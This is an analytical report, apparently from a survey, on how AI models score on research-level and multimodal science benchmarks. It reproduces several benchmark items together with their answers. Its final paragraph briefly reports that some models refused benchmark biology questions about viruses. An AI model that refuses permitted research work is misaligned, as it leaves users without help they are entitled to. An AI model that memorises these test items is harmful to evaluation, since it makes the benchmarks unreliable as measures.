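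A pass mark can make a modest improvement look larger. If many replies score just below 70%, a few extra points on each will turn a lot of failures into passes. The rubrics also reward thoroughness. One printed task supplies data on gene activity in a cervical cancer sample and asks for the one or two most promising targeted therapies. The rubric favours two target proteins, NECTIN4 and HER3, but 15 of its 76 marks are for naming three other candidates and giving figures for one of them. A reply that follows the prompt and recommends only the favoured two loses those 15 marks. Further training could raise scores by teaching a model more biology or by teaching it to list more candidates.

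OpenAI also built both the test and the model. It says in *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) that it designed LifeSciBench to measure and keep improving GPT-Rosalind, which raises the same worry as with FrontierMat. OpenAI describes GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as comparable to GPT-5.5 outside biology and gives this as its reason for not publishing results there. That may be true, but outsiders have no scores to check it against.

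The comparison is already a generation old. OpenAI's general-purpose models are now at GPT-6, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October, covers a successor to the specialised model. A laboratory choosing a model would benefit from a comparison of the June version of GPT-Rosalind with the plain GPT-6 models on LifeSciBench. If the GPT-6 models have caught up, the specialised training gave a lead of a few months, and if they haven't, it added abilities that general progress doesn't quickly supply.

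## How do research problems differ from exam questions, and how do models score on them?

An exam question normally contains everything needed to answer it and has a known answer. Research problems often leave out some of the information needed or have no known answer. Models that answer about 95% of exam-style questions correctly have mostly scored between 15% and 75% on benchmarks built from research. Part of that drop reflects a real weakness, mainly in predicting what an experiment will find. The rest comes from answer formats, scoring rules and faulty answer keys, which account for most of the drop on some benchmarks.

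### One formula in two problems

In the Hall-Petch exam question described earlier, the student puts a grain size and two constants into a formula and gets 59.8 MPa. A problem in FrontierMat applies the same formula to a copper alloy for electrical contacts. Chen and colleagues took it from a study in which researchers strengthened the alloy with graphene oxide, very thin sheets of carbon and oxygen, dotted with particles of cerium oxide. Adding 0.3% by weight raised the alloy's tensile strength (the most stress it can bear when pulled) from 276 MPa to 367 MPa. The model has to judge six statements. Three are about the strength at 0.5%, which the problem doesn't give.

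The additive also made the grains smaller. At 0.5%, their average size fell from 1.55 to 0.86 micrometres, and the Hall-Petch relation gives the resulting gain in strength:

0.071 × (1/√0.00000086 − 1/√0.00000155) = 0.071 × (1,078 − 803) = 19.5 MPa

The researchers measured 406 MPa, 130 MPa more than for the plain alloy, so smaller grains explain only about 15% of the gain. The additive also more than doubled the density of dislocations, the line defects that let a metal deform and that block one another when crowded. The textbook formula for their effect needs constants that the problem doesn't supply, and the usual values for copper give between 65 and 100 MPa. The graphene sheets carry part of the load too. If the three effects simply add up, that leaves 10 to 45 MPa for the graphene, yet the researchers concluded that load-sharing by the graphene was the most important effect. The answer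 key follows the researchers, but the figures in the problem neither confirm nor rule out their conclusion, because metallurgists have several ways of combining such effects and some give the graphene a larger share.

GPT-6 Astra calculated the 19.5 MPa correctly but selected only one of the three correct statements, the one about how the particles keep the graphene from clumping. On the strength at 0.5%, it replied that "none of the proposed numerical comparisons is established". That is strictly true, but a researcher would still make a guess. One statement put the strength within 25 MPa of 367, and another correctly put it above 390. The first 0.3% of additive had added 91 MPa, and another 0.2% at the same rate would bring the strength to about 428, which made the higher range more likely.

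The two problems differ in these ways:

| | Hall-Petch exam question | Copper alloy problem |
|---|---|---|
| Method | One standard formula | The solver decides which effects matter |
| Evidence | Complete | Some constants and one strength are missing |
| Competing explanations | None | Grain size, dislocations, load-sharing |
| Source of the answer | A calculation anyone can repeat | What one study measured and concluded |
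| "The data don't settle it" | Never the right answer | Defensible, but not among the options |

The evidence can also conflict. Another FrontierMat problem concerns a plastic reinforced with short carbon fibres. In tests on single fibres, one way of making the material gave the strongest bond between fibre and plastic, 130 MPa against 117.6 MPa for the next best. But the material made this way had a bulk strength of 214.2 MPa, below the 223.1 MPa of the material with the second-strongest bond. The researchers blamed voids that formed during processing. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 all explained why a better bond need not make a stronger material, but only GPT-6 Sol selected every correct statement.

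That problem also shows the risk of taking an answer key from one experiment. One of its correct statements is that the two bulk strengths lie within 10 MPa of each other. The measured difference was below that limit by 1.1 MPa, but the runner-up's measurements had a spread of ±9.9 MPa, so a second batch could easily have made the statement false.

### Research-level physics with exam-style answers

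Advanced subject matter alone doesn't make a problem research-grade in this sense. CritPt, for example, consists of unpublished problems at the frontiers of physics, but each has a definite answer that follows from the information given. Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, reported a score of only 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that gets about 95% on GPQA Diamond.

Physicists at Yale doubted the low scores on this and other physics benchmarks, which didn't match their experience of using the models. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of six benchmarks by specialists in the relevant subfields. CritPt's official answers are private, so the auditors worked out their own for 56 of the 70 challenges. Against these answers, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% before the auditors changed any questions, and 87.5% on the 54 challenges they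 kept after repairs.

The model solved about 23 of 70 challenges according to the official score and about 46 of 56 according to the audit. At least 23 challenges are therefore in dispute, far too many for run-to-run variation to explain. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the official grading. That is plausible, since on another benchmark, PHYBench, they found an automatic grader that gave no credit for a tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same number. But the auditors could see the models' responses, which may have influenced some of their own solutions. Comparing their answers with the official ones on the disputed challenges would settle whether the official grading explains the gap.

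The audit's result for the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam is weaker evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the auditors reviewed only questions that the model had missed on every attempt, and they dropped 86 of the 202 questions. Dropping that many failures would by itself raise the score by about this much. The flaws may well be real, but the questions the model got right could have similar flaws.

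If the CritPt audit is correct, models do nearly as well on frontier physics as on exam physics when the question gives enough information to determine the answer. A benchmark that is hard only because its subject is advanced will then saturate soon after someone fixes the grading.

### Questions tied to research tasks

The questions in *SDE* (Scientific Discovery Evaluation) are based on research projects rather than a syllabus. Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, asked panels of specialists in biology, chemistry, materials and physics to name research projects they cared about and break them into recurring tasks, or scenarios. The benchmark has 1,125 questions across 43 scenarios. One scenario is retrosynthesis, planning how to make a molecule by working backwards from it. Another is working out a molecule's structure from its nuclear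 magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum.

The best average scores were 75% in materials, 71% in biology, and 60% in both chemistry and physics. GPT-5, which had the top score in materials and physics, got 86% on GPQA Diamond. Scores also varied widely within chemistry, where GPT-5 got 85% on retrosynthesis and 23% on NMR structures. Song and colleagues argue that a project often stalls at its weakest step. A chemist who needs both skills would care more about the 23% than the 60% average for chemistry.

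It is less clear that the gap between GPQA and SDE measures research ability. Specialists need software for some SDE scenarios, such as inferring the electronic state of a metal complex from its structure alone. Others are close to exam questions, such as checking whether a molecule meets Lipinski's rule of five, a well-known guideline for oral drugs. DeepSeek's reasoning model got every question in that scenario right. All SDE questions are multiple-choice or have one exact answer. SDE therefore tests whether a model can do useful pieces of research work, but it lacks most of the difficulties of the copper alloy problem.

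Models from different developers also tended to fail on the same questions. Four leading models made the same mistake on four of 22 questions about making metal-organic frameworks, which are porous crystals. Song and colleagues suggest that the models share weaknesses because they learned from similar data. That may be right, but when four models give the same answer and it differs from the answer key, the key is worth checking too.

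These scores are from 2025, and the models are now several generations old. At the time, extra reasoning barely helped. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from medium to high increased its materials score from 74% to 75%.

### FrontierScience's two tracks

GPQA and SDE have different authors, formats and subjects, which makes them hard to compare. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by putting exam-style and research questions into one benchmark, FrontierScience. For its Olympiad track, 42 former medallists and national coaches wrote new questions with short answers. For its Research track, 45 scientists, from doctoral candidates to professors, wrote tasks like those that come up within a research project and take at least three to five hours. The public set has 100 Olympiad questions and 60 Research tasks, and they hold back the rest to detect leaks.

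Each Research task has a rubric worth ten points. GPT-5 acts as the judge, and a reply passes with seven. Wang and colleagues give GPT-5.2's results, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems* lists those of other models:

| Model | Olympiad (%) | Research (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 77 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 66 | 16 |
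| GPT-4o | 12 | under 1 |

The models rank in the same order on both tracks, so whatever makes a model better at olympiad questions seems to help with research tasks too. The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because a model that earned six points on every Research task would score zero, and some points require details that nothing in the task suggests. One task includes a question about how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a ring-shaped dye molecule affects its reactivity. To earn the full point on reactivity, a reply must describe specific reactions with hydroxide and hydrazine, which the task doesn't mention. A good chemist who hadn't seen the underlying work might discuss other reactions and lose the point.

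There is also no human score for comparison. Wang and colleagues left measuring one for later because the tasks are so specialised that each would need its own specialists. They also discarded or rewrote tasks in both tracks on which OpenAI's internal models did well, so the scores at launch were low partly by design.

Later scores on the Research track are higher, but not by much. Wizwand's *Scientific research reasoning on FrontierScience Research* (2026), a leaderboard updated in May, ranks ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro first with 33.4%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 25.2%, Claude Opus 4.6 with 23.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 20%. LLM Stats' *FrontierScience Research*, another leaderboard, lists Meta's Muse Spark at 38.3%. With 60 tasks, the standard error of such scores is about six points, so much of this ranking could be due to chance.

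In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 29.45 out of 30 on the theory paper of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, slightly more than the best human contestant, and 95% on GPQA Diamond. Yet four fifths of its replies on the Research track failed.

Newer models may do much better. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports a score of 60.3% on a version of LifeSciBench, the biology benchmark described in the previous section, but gives no FrontierScience score.

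### How FrontierMat was built and scored

FrontierMat comes closest to consisting entirely of problems like the copper alloy one. Most of its 330 problems came from articles. Chen and colleagues narrowed the articles they had screened to 2,186 that reported a specific experimental result with enough context for a question. The thirteen partner groups, nine of them academic, supplied the other 65 problems from their own work.

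Annotators with graduate training wrote the problems, and two language models checked each one against its source. Specialists then approved, revised or rejected each problem. They considered whether the question comes up in their own work, whether the withheld result matters, and whether a competent colleague might choose the wrong options. Because the specialists could see the answers, their approval is evidence that the problems are relevant, but not that a specialist could solve them. Chen and colleagues don't report a human score.

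Some problems require calculation rather than prediction. One, from a 1998 study, lists the strength of a laminate in four tests before and after ageing in hot, wet conditions. The model can identify the correct statements by calculating four percentages. The problem on braided carbon-fibre composites mentioned earlier in the report does require a prediction. The prompt gives the strengths of several braids at two angles, and the model must estimate a missing one. At 20 degrees, the braid with yarns in six directions was slightly weaker than the one with five, at 496 against 507 MPa. At 40 degrees, the five-direction braid had a strength of 290 MPa, so a sensible guess for the six-direction braid is a little less than that. The researchers measured 328 MPa, which made it the strongest of all. A model that reasoned sensibly from the data chose "about 250 MPa" and received no credit.

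Solving a problem like this depends partly on luck. An experienced engineer might know why six directions work best at 40 degrees, or might make the same wrong guess. The highest score anyone could earn by skill is therefore below 100%, and finding out how far below would require testing specialists without the answer key.

The best general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.7%. Scores on the 232 problems with several correct options depend heavily on the scoring rule, which gives half a point for an incomplete answer but nothing for one that includes a wrong option. Suppose a model rates one option as certainly correct and two others as probably correct. Giving only the certain option guarantees half a point, so adding the other two is worthwhile only if the chance that the complete set is right exceeds 50%.

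The models mostly didn't behave this way. Of the general-purpose models' wrong answers on these problems, 83% included at least one statement the study didn't support, and 49% contained every correct option plus at least one unsupported one. Claude Opus 5.5 selected an average of 3.03 options, while the key averages 2.33. GPT-6 Astra was the exception among the five. It selected every correct option plus at least one wrong one on only 19% of the problems, but left out correct ones on 30%, as it did with the copper alloy.

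Chen and colleagues conclude that models endorse what is plausible instead of what researchers observed. Some of the errors support this, and a few are worse than over-optimism. In a problem about ceramics for temperature sensors, GPT-6 Sol selected all six statements, including two that could not both be true because one put the withheld grain size below about 10.6 micrometres and the other put it above 12. But models may select too many statements partly because the prompt doesn't state the scoring rule.

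### Why cross-scale problems looked easier

Chen and colleagues labelled 130 problems as cross-scale because their answers depend on linking structure at one scale to behaviour at another. GPT-6 Astra scored 66.3% on these problems and 45.5% on the others, although one would expect cross-scale problems to be harder.

Cross-scale problems have a single correct option more often than single-scale problems do, and models score much higher on that format. All 65 problems from the research groups are also cross-scale, and the models did well on those. These differences can reverse a comparison. In an invented example, models score 90% on single-answer and 27% on multi-answer problems that are single-scale, but 82% and 18% on those that are cross-scale. Cross-scale problems are harder in both formats. But if half of the cross-scale problems and only a fifth of the single-scale ones are single-answer,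 models average 50% on cross-scale problems and about 40% on single-scale ones.

To remove both effects, Chen and colleagues excluded the research groups' problems and compared the remaining 265 within each format. On the 202 multi-answer problems, the five general-purpose models averaged 29.5% at the micro scale, 32.7% at the meso scale and 23.0% at the macro scale, but 17.5% across scales. Over both formats, the models scored 8.7 points lower on cross-scale problems. Randomly shuffling the scale labels produced a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

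Cross-scale problems seem harder for the models, but linking scales may not be the reason. The matched problems have the same format and origin but not the same topics. Electrical problems, for example, had the lowest matched scores of any topic (19.4%), and most of them are cross-scale.

In the matched figures, the five models lose most of their FrontierMat points on the multi-answer problems from the literature. They average only about 25% on these 202 problems but 49% on all 330, so they must average roughly 85% to 90% on the other 128, which are the single-answer problems from the literature and all the problems from the research groups. Even if the models got every one of those single-answer problems right, they must have averaged at least 70% or so on the research groups' problems.

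The models are already close to saturation on the 128 problems and do about as well on the 202 as someone who picks one option at random, so "barely half" describes neither part of the benchmark. A model that judges most of the statements in a problem correctly but selects one option too many gets zero, the same score as a model that judges them all wrong. Scoring each statement separately would show how much the models get right on those 202 problems, and Chen and colleagues already have the answers needed to do this.

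Models' high scores on the research groups' problems probably don't come only from recalling published outcomes, because some of the results were unpublished. The answer options, which a researcher wouldn't have, are more likely to have helped.

### Predicting advances with CUSP

FrontierMat usually supplies some of a study's measurements, while two other benchmarks require larger inferences. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds one of them, CUSP, from 4,760 advances made public between January 2024 and March 2026. Those in the natural sciences come from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Language models turned the abstracts into 17,429 questions, and people checked a sample of 200 advances.

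There are four types of question. On advances that became public after its training data ended, GPT-5.4, the strongest of the six models overall, did as follows:

- Will a stated result appear by a given date? It got 49.1% right, about the same as tossing a coin. Always answering "no" would have scored 57%.
- Which of four approaches will succeed? It got 79.2% right, when guessing would give 25%.
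- How could one solve the problem? Its proposals earned 5.04 points out of 10 from a model judge.
- When will the result appear? Its dates were 9.5 months too late on average.

A question about opioid painkillers illustrates the first type. Researchers had found that certain drugs strengthen the pain relief of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the opioids' effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 was asked whether anyone would show this by December 2025, and it answered no, on the grounds that such a specific finding was unlikely by then. It answered yes to an altered version in which the drugs did not strengthen the pain relief.

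Its reasoning in the first case is sound for the real world, where most specific findings predicted in advance don't appear on schedule. But a large share of the findings described in CUSP did appear, because the questions start from published successes. A model that doesn't adjust for this will answer "no" too often. This bias doesn't explain the whole result, though. A model with foresight should still favour the true version of a claim over the altered one more often than not, and Wu and colleagues' scoring corrects for a general leaning towards "yes" or "no".

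The late predictions are weaker evidence, because CUSP includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose a forecaster correctly expects a hundred advances to arrive over the next ten years. The benchmark would include only the ones that arrived early, and on those the forecaster would look too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues also note that guessing the average date of all the advances beats every model, but no forecaster could know that average in advance.

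The proposed solutions raise a similar difficulty. GPT-5.4's proposals were rated as fairly feasible, but scored only 3.3 out of 10 for agreement with what the researchers did. Several methods can often solve the same problem, and nobody has tried the ones the researchers didn't choose. A low agreement score shows that the model proposed a different method from the researchers, which is less serious than proposing one that wouldn't work.

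CUSP provides useful evidence on recall. GPT-5.4's training data run to August 2025, so they could cover most of the advances. The model scored only about 4 points lower on multiple-choice questions about later advances than on those about earlier ones, and about 1 point lower on yes-or-no questions. Published outcomes may leak into the training data, but a model seems to gain little from a single paper when the question doesn't name it.

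Wu and colleagues also tested people on 100 advances in AI. Given the same evidence as GPT-4o, participants answered 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for the model, and 67.0% of the multiple-choice questions, compared with 40.0%. So the outcomes were somewhat predictable. But the participants answered after the advances had been made, and although they were told to skip any they recognised, general knowledge of where the field had gone would have helped them. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored well below GPT-5.4 on the multiple-choice questions, so the comparison doesn't show whether people still beat the best models.

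### Predicting experiments with SciPredict

*SciPredict*, by Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, is smaller and more careful. Specialists chose experimental papers in physics, chemistry and biology that first appeared after 31 March 2025, described each set-up and wrote a question about the result. Of the 405 questions, 40% are multiple-choice, 32% require a written answer and 28% require a number within a range the specialists consider reasonable. The models had no web search, because they could have used it to look up the papers.

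Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%. Human specialists, each answering questions from their own subfield, scored about 20%. Guessing at random on the multiple-choice questions, which have three or four options, would earn 10 to 13 points of the total score if each question had one correct answer. Models scored highest on multiple-choice questions and lowest on those with numerical answers.

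One question shows why even specialists struggle. Researchers froze the larvae of a marine worm in several protective chemicals, and the question is which chemical gave the best survival after a three-minute exposure. The answer is that they all did equally well. Someone who knows the chemicals will look for reasons to prefer one, and exam questions are rarely about experiments in which every treatment gave the same result.

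Giving models the specialists' notes on prior findings and principles along with a question raised their scores by only about 3 points on average. When models wrote their own background notes first, their scores usually fell, apparently because the notes introduced misleading assumptions.

The human specialists had one clear advantage, which was knowing when their predictions were likely to be right. Each participant, human or model, rated how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment. Specialists were right about 5% of the time when they thought prediction infeasible and about 80% of the time when they thought it feasible. The models' accuracy stayed around 20% whatever rating they gave. A laboratory could use the specialists' forecasts to skip some experiments, but it couldn't do the same with the models' forecasts because it couldn't tell which ones were likely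 to be right. However, the specialists' overall accuracy was about 20%, so no more than about a quarter of their answers can have been in the group with 80% accuracy.

Other evidence suggests that poor calibration is not a fixed trait of models. On CUSP's multiple-choice questions, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy averaged about 3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the yes-or-no questions, the gap was between 16 and 31 points for all six models. Models may judge their own reliability better when comparing given options than when deciding whether something will happen. SciPredict's models are also about a year old, so its flat pattern may not hold for current ones.

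### Does exam skill carry over?

Stronger exam-takers do better on some parts of research problems, namely those that supply candidate explanations or ask for a long argument from known principles. On FrontierScience, the models that did better on olympiad problems also did better on the Research track. On CUSP, the models rank on the multiple-choice questions roughly as they do in general ability, from GPT-5.4 at 79% down to Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model from Meta, at 43%.

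There is little sign that models with higher exam scores are better at predicting the outcomes of experiments. All six models scored between 45% and 53% on CUSP's yes-or-no questions, in no particular order. In SciPredict, GPT-5.2 scored 20.6% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 18.2%, a gap of about one standard error, although GPT-5.2 is far stronger on exam-style questions. Sehwag and colleagues found a somewhat higher score, 25.3%, for Gemini 3 Pro, so the models do differ, but by much less than they do on exams.

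This may be because exam practice doesn't teach the judgement that forecasting needs, such as knowing which effects usually dominate in a given material. Alternatively, many of the outcomes may not be predictable from the information supplied, in which case differences in skill would not show up in the scores. The specialists' 5% accuracy on questions they called infeasible suggests that the second explanation applies to a large part of SciPredict. One could test this by scoring models only on the questions that specialists rated feasible and got right. If the models with high exam scores did better on those, exam skill would matter for forecasting, and the questions that nobody can answer would be obscuring its effect in the full set.

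## Can models draw conclusions from images, spectra and text together?

Models can usually find the main feature in a clean scientific figure and read the numbers printed on it. They are much less reliable when the answer depends on measuring distances and angles or combining several readings. The best scores on the main tests range from about 55% to 96%, partly because models can score fairly well on some tests without looking at the images.

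### From a peak to a phase

To interpret characterisation data, a researcher sees a feature, reads its value, works out what physical cause would produce it, and combines the result with the text's description of the sample. A model can fail at any of these steps, and a wrong final answer doesn't show which.

X-ray diffraction makes a good example because the steps are short. The atoms in a crystal lie in parallel planes, and X-rays reflected from neighbouring planes reinforce each other only at certain angles. Bragg's law relates such an angle θ to the distance d between the planes:

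nλ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength and n is a whole number, usually 1. The instrument records 2θ, so the reader has to halve the angle first.

MaterialFigBENCH, the set of 137 textbook problems with figures that Yoshitake and colleagues built, includes a problem of this kind. It shows the diffraction pattern of an unnamed metal, measured at a wavelength of 0.1542 nanometres. Each peak has a label such as (110), which identifies the planes that cause it, and the model has to find the spacing of the (110) planes. If it reads the peak at 44.7°, θ is 22.35° and the spacing is

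d = 0.1542/(2 × 0.3803) = 0.203 nm

The problem stops there, but a researcher would go on to identify the metal. In a cubic crystal, the edge of the repeating cube is d × √(h² + k² + l²), where h, k and l are the three digits of the label. For (110), that gives 0.203 × √2 = 0.287 nm, which matches iron at room temperature.

Without the label, this peak would be ambiguous, because nickel's strongest peak, from its (111) planes, lies at almost the same angle, about 44.5°. The next peak would distinguish the two metals, since iron has one near 65° and nickel has one near 52°. A sentence saying that the sample is a steel would also resolve the ambiguity.

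Yoshitake and colleagues accept any spacing from 0.1934 to 0.2104 nm, which allows for readings between 43° and 47°. That is fair to someone reading a small graph by eye, but it means a correct answer doesn't show that the model could tell iron from nickel. The problem also describes the metal as face-centred cubic, a structure in which the (110) reflection cancels out and leaves no peak. The (110) label fits iron's body-centred structure. The calculated spacing is the same either way, so the answer key is unaffected, but a reader who understood the pattern would notice the mismatch.

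### Right answers without the figure

Yoshitake and colleagues also submitted some problems without their figures, and the models often answered correctly anyway. One problem resembles the steel question from MaScQA. It asks how much ferrite (nearly pure iron) and how much pearlite (a finely layered mixture) will form when 2.5 kilograms of austenite containing 0.65% of an element called X cools to below 727 °C. The figure gives the two compositions needed to calculate this.

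Every version of ChatGPT got this right with no figure. Iron and 727 °C are enough to identify X as carbon, and the two compositions, 0.022% and 0.76%, are in every metallurgy textbook. The rest is arithmetic:

2.5 × (0.65 − 0.022)/(0.76 − 0.022) = 2.13 kg of pearlite

The remaining 0.37 kg is ferrite. Renaming carbon was meant to stop models from relying on memory, but the iron-carbon diagram, the most famous in materials science, was still recognizable. The iron-carbon problems were the only category in MaterialFigBENCH that models usually got right.

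Models that answer from memory aren't always right. On the diffraction problem, one GPT-5 reply without the figure gave a spacing of 0.256 nm, which is the (110) spacing of copper. The model had probably guessed copper because it is the best-known face-centred metal. In most other cases GPT-5 replied that it couldn't see the figure. The older o1 was more inclined to guess, and on a diffusion problem it gave "typical" values.

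Caption-matching tests can have a different shortcut. *Benchmarking Cross-Scale Perception Ability of Large Multimodal Models in Material Science* (Zheng, Chen and Qi, 2026) tested ten models on CSMBench, a set of 1,041 figures from 432 materials papers. In one task, the model picks a figure's true caption from four options. GPT-4.1 wrote the three false captions by changing the measurement technique, the material or a number in the true one.

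Suppose the true caption is "SEM image of ZrB2 made at 1050 °C", and the three wrong ones each change one detail: SEM to TEM, ZrB2 to TiB2, or 1050 to 950. Only the true caption agrees with the majority on all three details, so a model could choose it without the figure. This works only if each wrong caption changes a different detail, which may not be true of every question. Even without this shortcut, a micrograph doesn't normally show the temperature at which a sample was made, so a model that picks 1050 over 950 must often be getting the answer from somewhere else. The best model, ByteDance's Doubao 1.6 Vision, scored 95.6%.

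### Three controls

The simplest control is to ask the same questions without the images. If the score doesn't drop, the questions don't need the images. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, used this check to build SEE, a benchmark of 1,116 questions on laboratory data in chemistry, biology and materials science. They rewrote or dropped any question that a solver could answer from the text alone.

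Removing the image is a limited test of a model because most prompts demand an answer, so a model that guesses may only be following instructions. Han and colleagues therefore distinguish how often a model is right without the image from how often it points out that evidence is missing.

A second control swaps the image for one from another question. The model still receives an image, so it can't react to a missing one, and its answers should change if it was using the content. It is best to swap images of the same type, because a model might otherwise recognise a diffraction pattern, for example, and reply with whatever papers usually conclude from one.

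The third control changes a value in the image so that the correct answer changes too. If the figure in the austenite problem gave 0.90% instead of 0.76%, the correct amount of pearlite would be 1.79 kg, and an answer of 2.13 kg would show that the model had not used the value in the figure.

Yoshitake and colleagues ran a mild version of this on a similar steel problem. When they changed 0.76 to 0.77 and 0.022 to 0.0218 in the figure, the answers changed to match. So the same models that answered from memory without the figure used it when they had it. A good score without images therefore shows that the questions are weak, but not that the model ignores images.

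That test only involved numbers printed as text, which models read well. Testing whether they can read a graph would require shifting a curve. Yoshitake and colleagues did redraw their graphs, but in at least one problem, on the grain size of brass, they changed the slope of a line without moving the value needed for the solution. A model that remembered the textbook's answer would still have been correct, although the models mostly failed this problem.

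### Where the models fail

Comparing a model's performance on the same data given as an image and as text shows how much worse it does with the image. Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research*, using MaCBench, the set of about 1,150 image questions on which Zhu and colleagues later tested MatVerse. The questions cover reading published data, understanding experiments and interpreting results. Alampara's team made new images for most tasks, for example by photographing laboratory set-ups or plotting data.

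The table shows the average score of four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B. Guessing would score between 23% and 35%, depending on the task.

| Task on a diffraction pattern | Pattern as an image (%) | Pattern as numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Find the position of the strongest peak | 74 | 100 |
| Identify the type of crystal | 38 | 56 |
| Put the three strongest peaks in order | 29 | 37 |

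On the first task, the models lost points only because they had to read the data from an image. On the third, they did badly even when given the numbers as text. Alampara and colleagues interpret this as a weakness in multi-step reasoning. Sorting three numbers takes few steps, though, so the low score may come from the difficulty of searching a long list, or from something in the questions. Plainer wording didn't help. Each task has only 20 questions, so one question is worth five points, but the gap between 100% and 37% is far too large to be due to chance.

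Elsewhere in MaCBench, the models did well at recognising things and badly at anything that involved arrangement in space:

- They named laboratory equipment correctly 77% of the time, but were right only 46% of the time when comparing the safety of two laboratory scenes.
- They matched hand-drawn molecules to their names 80% of the time. When they had to say how two molecules with the same atoms differed in arrangement, they scored 24%, against 14% for guessing.
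- They counted the elements in a drawing of a crystal with 85% accuracy, and identified its symmetry with 45%.
- On images from atomic force microscopes, which map the height of a surface, they scored 24%, often failing to measure a length even when the image had a clear scale.

Alampara and colleagues also found that the crystals on which models answered correctly had more Google results than the ones they got wrong. This was true even for counting elements, where the picture contains the whole answer. The researchers take this as a sign that models match patterns from their training data. That may be so, but well-known crystals such as table salt also tend to be simple, which makes their elements easier to count.

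These models date from 2024, but Yoshitake and colleagues found a similar pattern in later ones. Through OpenAI's API, GPT-4o scored about 26% on MaterialFigBENCH, o1 about 36% and GPT-5 58.1%. Every model they tested failed on the same 37 of the 137 problems. Eight of those 37 involve naming directions or planes in a crystal, and another requires measuring distances on a phase diagram. Scores improved on graphs with a straight line on a logarithmic scale. On one such problem, GPT-4o was right in 30% of its attempts, and o1 and GPT-5 in 62.5%.

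A few answers also lost points for having too few digits. For example, when asked for the greatest load that a metal rod can bear, GPT-4o answered 57,915 newtons and was marked correct, while GPT-5 answered 58 kilonewtons and was marked wrong. Such cases make the newer models look slightly worse at reading figures than they are.

Yoshitake and colleagues suspect that memory played a role in one more case. Every model failed a question about silicon but correctly answered the matching question about germanium, which used the same graph. This is odd evidence for memory, because silicon is by far the more familiar material. The two curves lie in different places on a logarithmic scale, so one may be harder to read.

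### Why the scores differ so much

The next table gives the highest reported score on each test. The strongest model listed, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest score, so the tests differ greatly in difficulty.

| Test | Questions | Best score (%) | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSMBench, caption matching | 1,041 | 95.6 | Doubao 1.6 Vision |
| MatQnA, multiple choice | 2,219 | nearly 90 | several from 2025 |
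| MaCBench | 1,155 | about 67 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, MatVerse |
| MaterialFigBENCH | 137 | 58.1 | GPT-5 |
| SEE | 1,116 | 54.9 | Gemini 4 Argon |

The MaCBench figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an average of its task scores, weighted by the number of questions in each task. The same calculation reproduces the reported 57% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the Claude figure should be close. MatVerse therefore scores about the same as a leading general-purpose model from 2024, despite being trained on similar images. Over a quarter of the questions are about reading tables of compositions, which is weak evidence of how well a model interprets spectra or micrographs.

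The high score on *MatQnA* is probably due in large part to how its questions were written. GPT-4.1 wrote them from the text and figures of more than 400 papers, up to five for each passage, and people then reviewed them. The set has 4,968 questions, including open-ended ones, on ten measurement techniques. A program checked that every question had an image, but not that answering it required the image. For example, if a question about an XPS spectrum mentions a titanium peak at 458.5 electronvolts, a chemist will think of titanium dioxide without seeing the spectrum. GPT-4.1 was also one of the five models tested.

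CSMBench has a harder task, in which the model gets a figure with its caption and explains it in 100 to 300 words. GPT-4o compares the explanation with a paragraph from the original paper and scores it from 1 to 10. GPT-5.1 came first with 7.9. Zheng and colleagues worried that GPT-4o might favour models from its own family, so they added an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. On that measure the open-weight Qwen2.5-VL-72B was slightly ahead of GPT-5.1, although GPT-4o had scored it 1.4 points lower, so it is hard to say which model explains figures best. The caption usually names the material and the technique, so some of the explanation can come from general knowledge.

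Zheng and colleagues sorted the figures into atomic, micro, meso and macro scales. GPT-5.1's explanations scored highest at the micro scale (8.3) and lowest at the macro scale (7.5), possibly because macro figures are more often diagrams with no standard look. Each figure belongs to a single scale, so despite the paper's title, the test doesn't require models to link scales, unlike FrontierMat's cross-scale text problems. Only 53 figures are atomic-scale, so GPT-5.1's caption-matching score of 84.9% on them means 45 correct answers, compared with 50 for each of the two best models.

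SEE is the hardest of these tests to pass without looking at the images. Researchers who had at least a master's degree or were working towards a doctorate contributed the questions, drawing on published papers and their own experiments. The images include gels, NMR spectra, micrographs and diffraction patterns. At least two specialists reviewed each question, which was also checked for images that weren't needed.

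Gemini 4 Argon scored 54.9%, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53.7% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 53.2%. The first and third are about 19 questions apart, too few to rank them from the totals alone. Across all 28 models, the average score was lowest in materials science among the three fields (31.8%) and in organic and polymer materials among the subfields (27.8%). Claude models refused some biology questions on viruses and related topics, and Han and colleagues counted these refusals as wrong, so the Claude models' scores understate what they can do.

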